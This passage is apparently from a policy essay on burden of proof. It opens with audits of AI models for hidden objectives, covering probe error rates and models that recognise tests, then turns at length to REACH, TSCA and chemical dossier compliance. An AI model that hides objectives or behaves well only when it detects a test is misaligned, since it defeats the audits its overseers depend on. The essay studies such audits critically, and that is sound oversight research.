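Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. In activation patching, even a small choice, such as measuring effects in probabilities instead of logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates probabilities), can change which components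 look most important. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines for auditing experiments, and warn against trusting an audit system before people have tried it in practice.

Other 2026 reviews are similarly cautious. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* notes that many studies examine a model's prediction of a single fragment of text, while users get long answers. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

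### What a pass would be worth

Suppose 5% of frontier models have a hidden objective, and a test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Of 10,000 models, 500 would have a hidden objective, and the test would miss 25 of those. It would pass 9,405 of the 9,500 models without one. The chance that a model that passed had a hidden objective would be 25/9,430, or about 0.3%.

Now suppose the test catches only half of the hidden objectives that arise naturally. It would miss 250, and the chance would be 250/9,655, or about 2.6%. If it caught 15%, like the best agents with natural language autoencoders, the chance would be 4.3%, hardly better than with no test at all. In general,

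P(hidden objective | pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the share of models with a hidden objective, *s* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the rate of false alarms. When *f* is small, the value of a pass depends mostly on *s*, and nobody has measured *s* for natural cases.

Published results for probes don't show what share of models with hidden objectives a probe would catch, because they are usually rates per answer. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and is run on 1,000 answers from each model. It would flag about ten answers from an honest model and about 104 from a model that deceived in one answer out of ten, which is an obvious difference. A model that deceived in one answer out of 10,000 would probably not deceive at all in the sample, so the probe would also flag about ten of its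 answers. The same probe could therefore catch nearly all models with hidden objectives or almost none, depending on how often they deceive.

The probe's errors may also cluster in particular models. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so if training produced an unusual internal representation of deception, the probe might miss every deceptive answer that model gives. A 95% detection rate could mean that the probe misses one deceptive answer in 20 from every model, or every deceptive answer from one model in 20.

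To be 95% confident that a test catches at least 95% of hidden objectives, researchers would also need it to catch 59 independent cases out of 59, because a test with a 95% catch rate would do that just under 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, all of them planted. There may not be 59 confirmed cases that arose naturally, and any confirmed case is one that some method was able to find.

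### Claims a developer could support now

A law could still ask for internal evidence if it asked about the right things.

| Claim | Best available evidence | Can a developer support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain components contribute to the model's refusals | Activation patching on new prompts, with controls | Yes, for the kinds of prompt tested |
| The model recognises some tests more often than others | Descriptions or probes of activations, compared with real use | Yes, as a comparison |
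| Its good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests | Repeating the tests with that awareness suppressed | Partly, because suppression is incomplete |
| A particular answer is not deceptive | A linear probe | Only with error rates from artificial cases |
| The model has no hidden objective | All of the above, plus behavioural tests and training data | No |

The third claim is the most promising for a regulator because it bears directly on how far to trust the behavioural tests that companies already run, and because Anthropic has produced this kind of evidence for several models. A law could require developers to report results with and without suppression, and to include a control with random directions, without setting an acceptable difference.

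Claims that a model has no hidden objective need a different experiment from any that researchers have published. Several laboratories could train a few hundred models with flawed rewards of the kind that might produce hidden objectives by accident, and a few hundred more with the flaws repaired. A separate group would decide which models had acquired a hidden objective, using the full training records and a sealed set of situations in which such an objective would pay off. Auditors would see neither the records nor the situations. Some would get only behavioural access, some would also get the activations and weights, and some would get the training data as well. Each would have to give one verdict per model.

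To establish a false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the auditors would need to clear about 299 harmless models without a mistake. They would also need the 59 natural cases, and researchers can't be sure of producing that many. Even a smaller trial would show whether, at the same false-alarm rate, auditors with access to internals catch hidden objectives that behavioural auditors miss. If they did, and the advantage held as models got larger, the case for a mandate would be much stronger. If access to training data made most of the difference, as it seems to have in 2025, legislators should require that instead.

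Any version of the experiment would be flawed because everyone would count a model as harmless if it hid its objective from both the auditors and the group with the sealed tests.

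## How REACH and other chemical laws shift the burden of proof

No AI law requires anybody to pay for an experiment like that. Chemical regulators faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s. Toxicologists already had standard tests for whether a substance causes cancer or birth defects, but nobody had run them on most substances on sale.

### The missing data

From 1981, a company that wanted to sell a new chemical in the European Community had to supply test results, starting at 10 kilograms a year, while the 100,106 substances already on the market could stay there untested. In a 2001 white paper, the European Commission estimated that companies sold about 30,000 of these older substances in quantities above one tonne a year, and that old substances made up more than 99% of the total volume. The rule also gave companies a reason to keep using an old, untested solvent instead of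 paying to test a new one that might be safer.

A 1993 regulation made public authorities, not companies, responsible for assessing the risks of old substances. The authorities chose about 140 priority substances and assessed them slowly.

Several surveys estimated how much safety data was missing. In *Toxicity Testing* (1984), the US National Research Council estimated that no toxicity information was available for 78% of the industrial chemicals made in quantities above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. The figure was 76% for chemicals made in smaller quantities, so the high-volume chemicals were no better tested. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, looked at 100 high-volume chemicals and found that 71% lacked the data for even a basic health screening. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then looked for results from six basic kinds of test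 on nearly 3,000 such chemicals. It found no results for 43% of them and results from all six kinds of test for only 7%. A 1999 European survey of 2,465 substances with volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year found a full basic set of data for 14% and no data for 21%.

These surveys used different lists of tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They also relied on data that outsiders could obtain. Companies presumably had some of the missing results, but a regulator couldn't act on results it couldn't see.

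### What a company must supply

REACH replaced this system in stages from 2007. Article 1 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the legal text of REACH, makes manufacturers, importers and industrial users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm people or the environment. Where the law requires registration, *Article 5 No data, no market* (2006) bars companies from making a substance in the EU or putting it on the market until they have registered it.

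REACH requires a manufacturer or importer to register a substance only if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. Polymers, which include most plastics, are exempt, and so are waste and radioactive substances. Other laws cover medicines and food additives. Member states can also allow exemptions in the interests of defence.

To register a substance, a company submits a dossier, a file of safety data, to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The dossier must cover a list of endpoints, each of which is one property to test, such as toxicity to reproduction. The list grows with tonnage:

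| Tonnes a year, per company | Main endpoints added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term poisoning, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 or more | Effects of 28 days' repeated exposure, a first screening for harm to reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish |
| 100 or more | Effects of 90 days' exposure, harm to the foetus, long-term toxicity to water life, accumulation in fish |
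| 1,000 or more | Harm to the foetus in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction, long-term toxicity to soil life |

Each level has exceptions. For example, companies can register many older substances in quantities of one to ten tonnes with little more than physical and chemical data, unless there are signs of a hazard.

Tonnage is a crude substitute for exposure. Two companies that each make 90 tonnes of a substance stay below the 100-tonne level, even though together they put 180 tonnes on the market. A company that makes 900 kilograms of something highly toxic doesn't have to register it. But a company knows its tonnage before it does any tests, and an inspector can check it against invoices.

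### A solvent at 150 tonnes a year

Suppose a Belgian company plans to make 150 tonnes a year of a solvent for industrial cleaning. Before registering the solvent, it must ask ECHA whether anyone else has registered the same substance. A German company has already registered it at 40 tonnes a year.

The two companies must normally submit their hazard data jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, files the shared data, and each company files its own identity, tonnage and uses. The Belgian company may not repeat the German company's animal tests, so it must ask for the results and pay a share of the cost. The law requires the terms to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. A company can submit some data separately if, for example, it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies or sharing would disclose commercially sensitive information.

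At 40 tonnes, the German company did not need the tests that start at 100, so the Belgian company has to fill those gaps. It doesn't always need a new experiment. Annex XI of REACH allows several substitutes:

- **Existing evidence.** Older studies may be good enough, or several weak ones may point the same way.
- **Read-across.** The company can use results from a similar substance, such as a solvent whose molecule is one carbon atom longer.
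- **Computer models and cell tests.** Software can predict some properties from a molecule's structure, and laboratories can measure others without animals.
- **Data waivers.** The company can justify leaving out a test that is technically impossible, for example because the substance reacts violently with water, or one that is unnecessary because exposure is negligible.

REACH allows these substitutes partly to spare animals. It permits animal tests only as a last resort, although most of its standard requirements are still based on them (Stoykova, 2025, *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*). The company itself writes the scientific justification for each substitute, and much of the later trouble with dossiers began with these justifications.

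Because the solvent exceeds ten tonnes, the company must also write a chemical safety report. If the solvent is hazardous, the report has to compare the exposure of workers and others with a level that should do no harm. ECHA's guidance derives this level by dividing the highest dose that had no harmful effect in animals by a series of safety factors:

safe level = (highest harmless dose) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄)

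Suppose rats tolerated 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in the German company's 28-day study. To find a safe level for workers, the company would usually divide that dose by 4 for the difference in size between rats and humans, 2.5 for other differences between species, 5 for differences among workers and 6 for the difference between 28 days and a working lifetime. That means dividing by 300 in total, so the safe level is 0.33 milligrams per kilogram a day. If the company estimates that workers absorb 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, their exposure is 1.5 times the safe level, and the company must improve the ventilation or restrict the use.

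A 90-day study that also found no harm at 100 milligrams would cut the last factor from 6 to 2. The safe level would rise to one milligram, and the same workplace would be acceptable. Because the formula sets a lower safe level when the evidence is weaker, a company can gain by testing. But the company also estimates the exposure, and an optimistic estimate costs less than a 90-day study.

### Three weeks to a registration number

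The Belgian company registers before running the 90-day study. For tests required from 100 or 1,000 tonnes, REACH asks companies without adequate data to submit a testing proposal, so that ECHA can stop unnecessary animal experiments. A dossier can therefore count as complete even when some entries are only plans for tests.

ECHA normally has three weeks to check that every required entry contains a result, a justification or a proposal. This check does not cover the quality of the data or whether the justifications are sound. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the company can start production.

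A registration number shows that the company has submitted the required evidence, not that ECHA has found the substance safe. A dossier can be complete even if its data show that the substance causes cancer, and many known carcinogens are registered.

ECHA then reviews the testing proposal. Others get 45 days to supply existing information that might make an animal test unnecessary, and ECHA must draft a decision within 180 days of receiving the proposal. The company has 30 days to comment on the draft, and the member states have another 30 to propose changes. Even without a dispute, about eight months could pass before ECHA orders the study, and by then the company could have made some 90 tonnes of solvent. The study might take another year or more.

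The timetable was much longer for substances already on sale when REACH began. Companies that had notified ECHA in advance could keep selling them until a deadline that depended on tonnage and known hazards. The deadline was November 2010 for the largest volumes, May 2013 for most substances above 100 tonnes and May 2018 for the rest. ECHA then had until June 2016 to draft decisions on the testing proposals from the 2013 group. If the solvent had been already on sale then, the EU might not have ordered its 90-day study until nine years after REACH took effect.

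### Who must prove harm after registration

ECHA examines the contents of only some dossiers. In a compliance check, its staff decide whether the data and justifications meet the legal requirements and can order the company to supply what is missing by a deadline. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. National authorities are responsible for penalties.

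If a substance raises concern, a member state can evaluate it more thoroughly. Suppose the 90-day study shows damage to the rats' testes. The evaluating country has 12 months to decide whether it needs more information, and ECHA can then order tests outside the standard list, such as measurements of the solvent in workers' blood.

The authorities can then use two different procedures to control the solvent. Under authorisation, they first identify it as a "substance of very high concern", a category that includes substances that probably cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm in humans, and those that persist and accumulate in the environment. The Commission can then put the solvent on a list with a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without permission. Applicants have to show that they adequately control the risk or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the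 risk and there is no suitable alternative.

Under restriction, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk before they limit or ban particular uses of a chemical for everybody. ClientEarth's *No data, no market* (2023), in which the campaign group calls for reform, reports that the EU adopted 28 restrictions between January 2011 and March 2022. That is about 2.5 a year, whereas the EU had expected 11 a year when it adopted REACH. The pace has hardly changed since. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions from 2022 to July 2026, with six more in the final stages.

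ClientEarth blames much of the delay on gaps in companies' data, especially about how their customers use the substances. That seems plausible, though governments also have to negotiate restrictions, and better data would not end their disagreements. REACH requires every registrant to produce information, but companies have to justify continued use only for the few substances the authorities have listed, and the regulator still has to prove harm for the rest.

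### The American law of 1976 and its reform

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, companies mostly did not have to produce test data unless the regulator required it. About 62,000 substances already on the market could stay there. To order tests on one of them, the EPA had to issue a formal rule, which required two findings. The first was that existing data were insufficient and testing was necessary. The second was that the substance might present an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide it.

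The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that a testing rule could take two to ten years. By then the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 substances.

The rules for new chemicals were little better. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began production, but it did not have to do any tests for the notice. According to the same audit, only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. If the agency did nothing within the 90 days, the company could go ahead, so the law gave companies a reason not to test.

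Even good evidence of harm did not always allow the EPA to restrict a chemical. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that a less burdensome measure would fail.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before a company can sell it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because the agency has not objected. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can begin production. If the information is insufficient, the agency must issue an order that restricts the chemical or prohibits it until the company supplies more. But Congress did not require a minimum set of tests, so a company can still submit a notice without any toxicity data and leave the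 EPA to estimate the risk from data on similar chemicals.

The 2016 law also made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and it removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American industry was known to use. For other old chemicals, the law requires the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way, with a basic limit of three years for each. At that minimum rate, evaluating the roughly 42,000 substances in active use would take more than 6,000 years. Most will never need a full evaluation, but companies can sell all of them in the meantime.

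REACH and the reformed American law therefore have opposite weaknesses. European regulators receive more data on a new chemical but do not have to decide whether it is safe before it is sold. In the United States, the EPA must make that decision first, but it may base it on very little data.

### Pesticides and the South Korean law

Pesticide laws require companies to submit data and regulators to decide whether to approve the product. In the United States, a company must apply to the EPA for each product and supply the studies that the agency's rules require for that kind of product and use. The EPA can approve the product only if it finds, among other things, that the product will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that includes risks to people and weighs them against economic and social benefits. American law calls this approval "registration",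 a word that REACH uses for filing a dossier. The EPA must review each approval every 15 years.

In the EU, the Commission approves a pesticide's active ingredient, usually for no more than ten years at first, and national authorities then authorise each product that contains it. For example, the EU will not normally approve an ingredient it has classified as a probable human carcinogen unless people's exposure is negligible. Because these rules are stricter than REACH registration, Article 15 of REACH treats active ingredients in pesticides as already registered for that use.

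Even an approval system can have gaps. The National Research Council's 1984 survey found no toxicity information for 38% of the substances in pesticides, a group that included solvents and other supposedly inert ingredients. The EPA can also approve some products on condition that the company supplies missing studies later. Regulators can manage this much scrutiny partly because only hundreds of active ingredients are in common use, not tens of thousands.

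South Korea adopted a law modelled on REACH in 2013, two years after its health authorities linked fatal lung injuries to disinfectants that people put in their humidifiers. When the law took effect in 2015, companies had to register new substances but only 510 existing ones. Since 2019, they have had to register all non-exempt existing substances above one tonne a year, with deadlines from 2021 for the largest volumes to 2030 for the smallest. An existing solvent at 150 tonnes a year, for example, would have had to be registered by the end of 2024. This gradual start gave the authorities some experience before most of the dossiers arrived.

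### Where reform stands in late 2026

The Commission announced a major revision of REACH in 2020 and then repeatedly postponed it. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would make no proposal because companies needed legal certainty.

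The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers, lists the problems the revision was supposed to fix, including incomplete dossiers, slow restrictions and imports that break the rules. Inspectors in 29 European countries had recently found that one in three substances they checked in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. European chemical companies were also struggling with high energy costs and foreign competition, and had asked for stable rules.

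The Commission still plans to change REACH's annexes, which it can do through a committee of member states without new legislation. A registration duty for polymers now seems to have been ruled out, but the Commission could still require more data at low tonnages. The annexes list the tests, so changing them could matter a great deal.

In early 2026, both houses of the US Congress held hearings on draft amendments to TSCA. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that the House draft would change when the EPA can regulate new and existing chemicals and speed up its decisions on new ones. The Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals and would extend by 20 years the EPA's power to charge companies fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). As these articles describe them,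 the drafts focus on how the EPA judges risk and how quickly, rather than on a European-style minimum set of data.

Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended the fee power only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) says the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but is unlikely to make more substantive changes. Any wider reform would then be left to the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027.

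## Did companies supply the data, and how did they avoid it?

Companies filed tens of thousands of dossiers under REACH, but many lacked data that the law required. ECHA's three-week completeness check could not detect these gaps. The best evidence of them comes from two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency (UBA), which began reviewing the dossiers in 2014.

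### The German screening of 1,814 dossiers

Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, collected 1,932 dossiers on substances that were on the market before REACH and that companies made or imported at a rate of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. The companies had registered the substances by 2010, and the researchers used the dossiers as they stood in March 2014, so companies had several years to correct mistakes.

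The reviewers left out 118 dossiers, nearly all because the company had assessed a whole category of substances together. For the other 1,814, they checked eight items, which they called endpoints. Three concerned human health (genetic damage, repeated exposure and reproduction). The other five concerned the environment, including whether the substance breaks down and whether it is toxic to water life. For each endpoint, a reviewer worked through a fixed series of questions, including whether a study followed an accepted guideline and whether the company had tested the right substance.

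*Results from the German REACH-Compliance Project* (Eisenträger, 2015) reports that three people did the review in a year. They made more than 14,500 judgements, or about 22 per person per working day, so they had no time for difficult scientific arguments. When a company offered a substitute for a standard test, or a reason for omitting it, the reviewer usually marked the endpoint "complex" and moved on.

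A dossier counted as non-compliant if it failed on any endpoint, and as compliant only if it passed on all eight. Of the dossiers, 58% were non-compliant, 42% were complex and one was compliant.

Only one dossier was found compliant, mostly because of the review method. A dossier that used read-across correctly for one endpoint would normally be classed as complex rather than compliant. Reviewers could mark only 4% of dossiers compliant on toxicity to water life and 5% on reproduction, so hardly any could have passed on everything. Four-fifths of the passes on reproduction were for substances whose official hazard classification made the test unnecessary.

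The 58% figure is more informative because it counts only dossiers in which the reviewers found a definite fault. It is still strict, since most of these dossiers failed on only one or two endpoints. Springer and colleagues accept that their rule was strict but think it was justified for substances that companies sell in such large quantities.

### Why the percentages differ so much

On the average endpoint, only about 12.5% of the dossiers failed. This is compatible with 58% of dossiers failing overall, because each dossier had eight chances to fail. If every endpoint had a 12.5% failure rate and the failures were independent, the share of dossiers with at least one failure would be

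1 − (1 − 0.125)⁸ = 66%

The actual figure was a little lower, so failures must have been somewhat concentrated in the same dossiers.

Confusing the average failure rate per endpoint with the share of dossiers that had any fault can make the results look much better than they were. In BfR's updated figures (2018), the average failure rate per endpoint for these high-volume substances had risen to 32%. Euractiv's headline, listed in Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non compliant*, was that 32% of chemicals broke EU rules. But 61% of dossiers failed on the worst endpoint, so at least 61% had a fault.

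The average had risen because the researchers had gone back to the complex cases, which included both good alternatives to testing and poor excuses for not testing. Up to half of the complex cases on accumulation in living things concerned inorganic or electrically charged substances, for which no suitable test existed. About three-quarters of those on reproduction contained no results from any of the standard studies.

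*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues 2017, published by UBA in 2018) re-examined the same 1,814 dossiers. It checked whether the justifications in nearly 7,000 undecided entries had the parts that the law requires. For example, a company may omit a cell test for chromosome damage if it has adequate results from an animal test, so the reviewer looked for the animal test. If the company had used read-across, the reviewer looked for a reliable study of the other substance and a stated reason for treating the two as similar. The reviewer did not judge whether that reason was chemically sound, so some entries that passed may still have been scientifically wrong.

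*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) then reported on substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The table shows averages per endpoint for both groups. The 2015 row is an estimate from the results for each endpoint, and the last row is based on Food Packaging Forum's *UBA third report on compliance of REACH registrations*.

| Substances and date of results | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
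|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more, 2015 | 23% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 1,000 tonnes or more, 2018 | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, 2018 | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, 2020 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

The summary in the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) puts the last compliant figure at 48% instead of 45%, which makes little difference.

Between 2015 and 2018, the non-compliant share for the largest substances rose by about 20 percentage points, while the compliant share rose by only about eight. The comparison is rough because the later study split reproduction into two endpoints, but it suggests that around 70% of the entries the researchers resolved between the two studies were non-compliant. If the 37% still unresolved were non-compliant at the same rate, well over half of all entries would be non-compliant. Their rate may be lower, because some contained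 elaborate arguments that would have taken too long to assess, which suggests that those companies had made some effort to comply.

The smaller-volume substances did somewhat better, perhaps because the law requires fewer tests for them. Even so, CIRS Group's *Nearly Half of REACH Dossiers Possibly Non Compliant* reports that in a subset of 500 dossiers, 46% failed on toxicity to aquatic life and 9% failed on reproductive toxicity.

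### ECHA's own checks

ECHA has generally reported higher failure rates than these. By the end of 2013, it had completed more than 1,000 compliance checks on dossiers from the 2010 deadline and found 69% of them deficient on at least one endpoint. Leena Ylä-Mononen, then ECHA's director of evaluation, gave this figure in BfR's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a collection of workshop abstracts. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) gives a rate of about 91% for 2016, based on 168 requests for more information from 183 checks.

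ECHA mostly picks dossiers it already suspects, so these rates don't describe the average dossier. Suppose 300 of 1,000 dossiers are deficient, and a preliminary screening flags 80% of the deficient ones and 20% of the sound ones. A full check of the 380 flagged dossiers (240 deficient and 140 sound) would then find 63% deficient, although the true rate was 30%. But ECHA's experts examine each dossier more thoroughly than the German reviewers could, so they should find faults that a quick screening misses.

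Since 2015 ECHA has concentrated on high-volume substances with gaps in the most important data and a high potential for exposure, though it still picks a few at random so that no company can assume it won't be checked. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but a change in the failure rate among the substances ECHA checks may only show that it has become better at choosing which ones to check.

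ECHA's latest figures measure its output more than the overall quality of dossiers. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* lists 190 full compliance checks concluded that year, ten fewer than planned, partly because of staffing changes and IT problems. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* also counts 24 checks on particular points. The 214 checks covered nearly 1,200 dossiers, because one check of a joint submission counts for every company that relies on it.

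ECHA also adopted 208 final decisions on compliance checks in 2025. Many of these came from checks started in earlier years, so dividing 208 by 214 does not give a failure rate. ECHA carried out fewer checks in 2025 than in 2024, when it completed 313, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* counts 1,198 decisions from 2021 to 2025, which required 6,693 pieces of information in total. One of the worst gaps concerned nanoforms, versions of a substance made of extremely small particles. Most companies that sell them had not supplied the toxicity data the law requires.

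So the problem continued after the rush before the 2010 deadline, and it also affects newer substances. Britain has run its own version of REACH since it left the EU. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator HSE, describes checks on substances that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021. HSE completed 13 of these checks in 2025, and six led to a draft decision against the company. That is a small sample, but these companies knew the rules from the start.

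### What industry replied

Edgar Leibold of BASF, the German chemical company, spoke for registrants at the 2015 workshop. He described constant pressure to update dossiers after registration, and argued that the many updates and ECHA's many decision letters showed that REACH was working. He had a point about the updates, because companies would hardly have made them without the law. But the decision letters also show how often companies did not supply data until ECHA asked for it.

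Companies can also fairly object that a missing study doesn't make a substance dangerous, and that a dossier with one faulty entry out of eight isn't worthless. The German researchers thought some failures came from complicated test requirements and unclear guidance. Genetic damage had the highest failure rate in the 2015 screening, at 28%, and its testing rules are unusually hard to follow because the results of one test determine which test comes next.

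In 2019 Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, launched a programme in which member companies agreed to review and improve their dossiers in cooperation with ECHA. This was a useful response, but companies that ignore a legal duty seem unlikely to join a voluntary programme.

### How companies met the letter of the law

Companies replaced or omitted standard tests for about 70% of the entries that BfR assessed, and for 93% of those on one endpoint. REACH allows this if the company gives a reason, but a dossier entry can be filled in whether or not the reason is good.

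**Read-across** accounted for about half of the substitutes and omissions for human health endpoints in the 2015 screening. A company can lawfully use data on one substance for another if it explains why the two should have the same effects, for instance because the body turns both into the same products. Similar structures are not enough. The solvents hexane and heptane differ by one carbon atom, but the body converts hexane into a compound that damages nerves and produces far less of any comparable compound from heptane, so a company that used a heptane study to show that hexane was safe for nerves would be badly wrong. Oertel and colleagues often found that companies had not adequately justified or documented their read-across. Read-across becomes abuse when a company knowingly leaves out a relevant difference, but a reviewer usually can't tell this from an oversight.

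**Data waivers** can be just as reasonable. Nobody needs to test whether a substance accumulates in fish if it never reaches water. In the sample of complex cases that Springer and colleagues examined more closely, companies often omitted the long study of reproduction, arguing that the substance had shown little toxicity in other tests. This argument can be acceptable if the company also shows that people have little exposure to the substance, but companies mostly hadn't. Others cited existing studies of repeated exposure that were shorter than the required 90 days. Such waivers spare animals, but they don't settle what the missing tests were meant to find out.

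**Tests on a different material** from the one registered were common. Oertel and colleagues compared the substance in each key study with the one the company had registered, leaving out studies labelled as read-across. The two matched in 66% of studies and differed in 28%, and the researchers couldn't tell in the other 6%. An industrial product may contain impurities that a pure laboratory sample lacks, and an impurity can be the most toxic part. A company that deliberately tested a cleaner sample than the product it sells would be cheating. But some companies may have intended read-across and forgotten to label it, and they could perhaps fix that with a paragraph of explanation instead of a new animal study.

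In the 2015 screening, 196 dossiers contained **testing proposals** instead of results on reproduction, and 120 contained them instead of results on repeated exposure. Submitting a proposal is lawful, and compulsory for the larger animal studies, but the company can sell the substance while it waits. The procedure caused most of the delay, and the company is at fault only if it stalls after ECHA has approved the study.

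**Claiming a lighter category** can let a company avoid most of the tests. REACH requires much less information about an intermediate, a substance used up in making another one, if it is kept under strictly controlled conditions. This makes sense for a chemical that never leaves a sealed reactor, but a company that claims the status for something its customers also use as a solvent avoids tests it is required to do. ECHA has written to companies asking them to correct their dossiers on this point. A company could also avoid the tests that start at 100 tonnes, either lawfully by limiting its production to 99 or fraudulently by reporting 99 when it makes 120.

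**Leaving a joint submission** is lawful for a company with a good reason, but it can also be a way to avoid paying for the shared data. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers, covering 11 substances, from companies that had left and found almost all the dossiers non-compliant. ECHA chose these dossiers for scrutiny, so they may not be typical of all companies that leave.

**Not updating** the dossier is the simplest method, because the company does nothing. REACH requires companies to revise a dossier when the tonnage, the uses or the knowledge of hazards change. In 2019, 55% of companies had no system for ensuring this and 18% were in breach of the duty, according to ECHA figures relayed by Food Packaging Forum. Companies that share a registration often stop contributing once they have their registration numbers, which leaves the lead company to pay for updates. Hammon, in *Ongoing Dossier Updates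 Seen As Big REACH For Industry*, reports on a study for ECHA that found more ignorance and confusion than deliberate avoidance. Many companies did not know that they had to update, were unsure who was responsible or lacked the staff. Failing to update is still a breach of the law, and it does nothing to spare animals. ECHA again named late updates as an obstacle to its work when it announced its 2026 report, in a text reposted by Certifico (2026).

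### When a company is better off not knowing

European companies at least had to enter something in each box on the form. Most American notices of new chemicals contained no test data. Not testing was often a reasonable commercial decision, because a company had to submit any relevant results it already had, and these could hurt its case as well as help it.

Suppose a toxicity test costs $50,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a hazard, which would lead the EPA to impose restrictions that cost the company $2 million. The expected cost of testing is

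$50,000 + 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $450,000

If the company doesn't test, the EPA has to guess from similar chemicals. If it recognises a quarter of the hazards this way and raises no false alarms, the chance of restrictions falls to 5% and the expected cost to $100,000. The company saves $350,000 by not testing, and the people who handle the chemical bear the risk.

American law also requires companies to tell the EPA promptly if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. This is a good rule, but it covers only what a company has learned. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in civil penalties, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects, over allegations that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The information included 1981 evidence, from blood samples, that PFOA could pass from a pregnant woman to her foetus. A company that had never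 taken those samples would have had no such evidence to report.

The 2016 reform made it less advantageous for companies to avoid testing, because the EPA must now restrict a new chemical if it has too little information to judge the risk. In the example, suppose the EPA responded to the missing test with the same $2 million restrictions in 25% of cases. Not testing would then cost $500,000 on average, and the company would do better to test. But the EPA can still decide that an estimate from similar chemicals is enough, so the incentive to test depends on how readily the agency treats missing data as a reason to restrict a chemical.

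REACH avoids part of this problem because its list of required tests doesn't depend on what the company suspects. A European company can't lawfully skip a required study just because it fears the result. But it can submit a waiver with little justification, which has much the same effect if nobody reads it.

### From a compliance check to a penalty

ECHA rejects few dossiers at registration. In 2025 it issued about 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones, in cases where a company had failed to complete its data or pay its fee. Most enforcement against poor data therefore has to happen after the company has started selling.

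In 2020, after the German results, the Commission raised ECHA's checking target from 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band to 20%. The deadline was the end of 2023 for registrations of 100 tonnes or more, and it is the end of 2027 for smaller ones. By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of the total. Those checks took 17 years, so a company that filed a poor dossier could still expect it to go unchecked for a long time.

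When ECHA finds a gap during a check, it sends the company a draft decision, considers its comments, consults the member states and then sets a deadline for the missing data. In 2025 it followed up such requests for 241 substances. Companies had supplied the requested data in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30% to national authorities for enforcement. The possible fines vary widely between countries.

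Tony Musu of the European Trade Union Confederation argued at the 2015 workshop that this was too gentle. He complained that ECHA's powers ended when a company ignored its request, and that the national inspectors who took over were chronically short of staff. The unions wanted ECHA to publicly name non-compliant companies and to withdraw the registration number of any company whose dossier was nearly empty or very poor.

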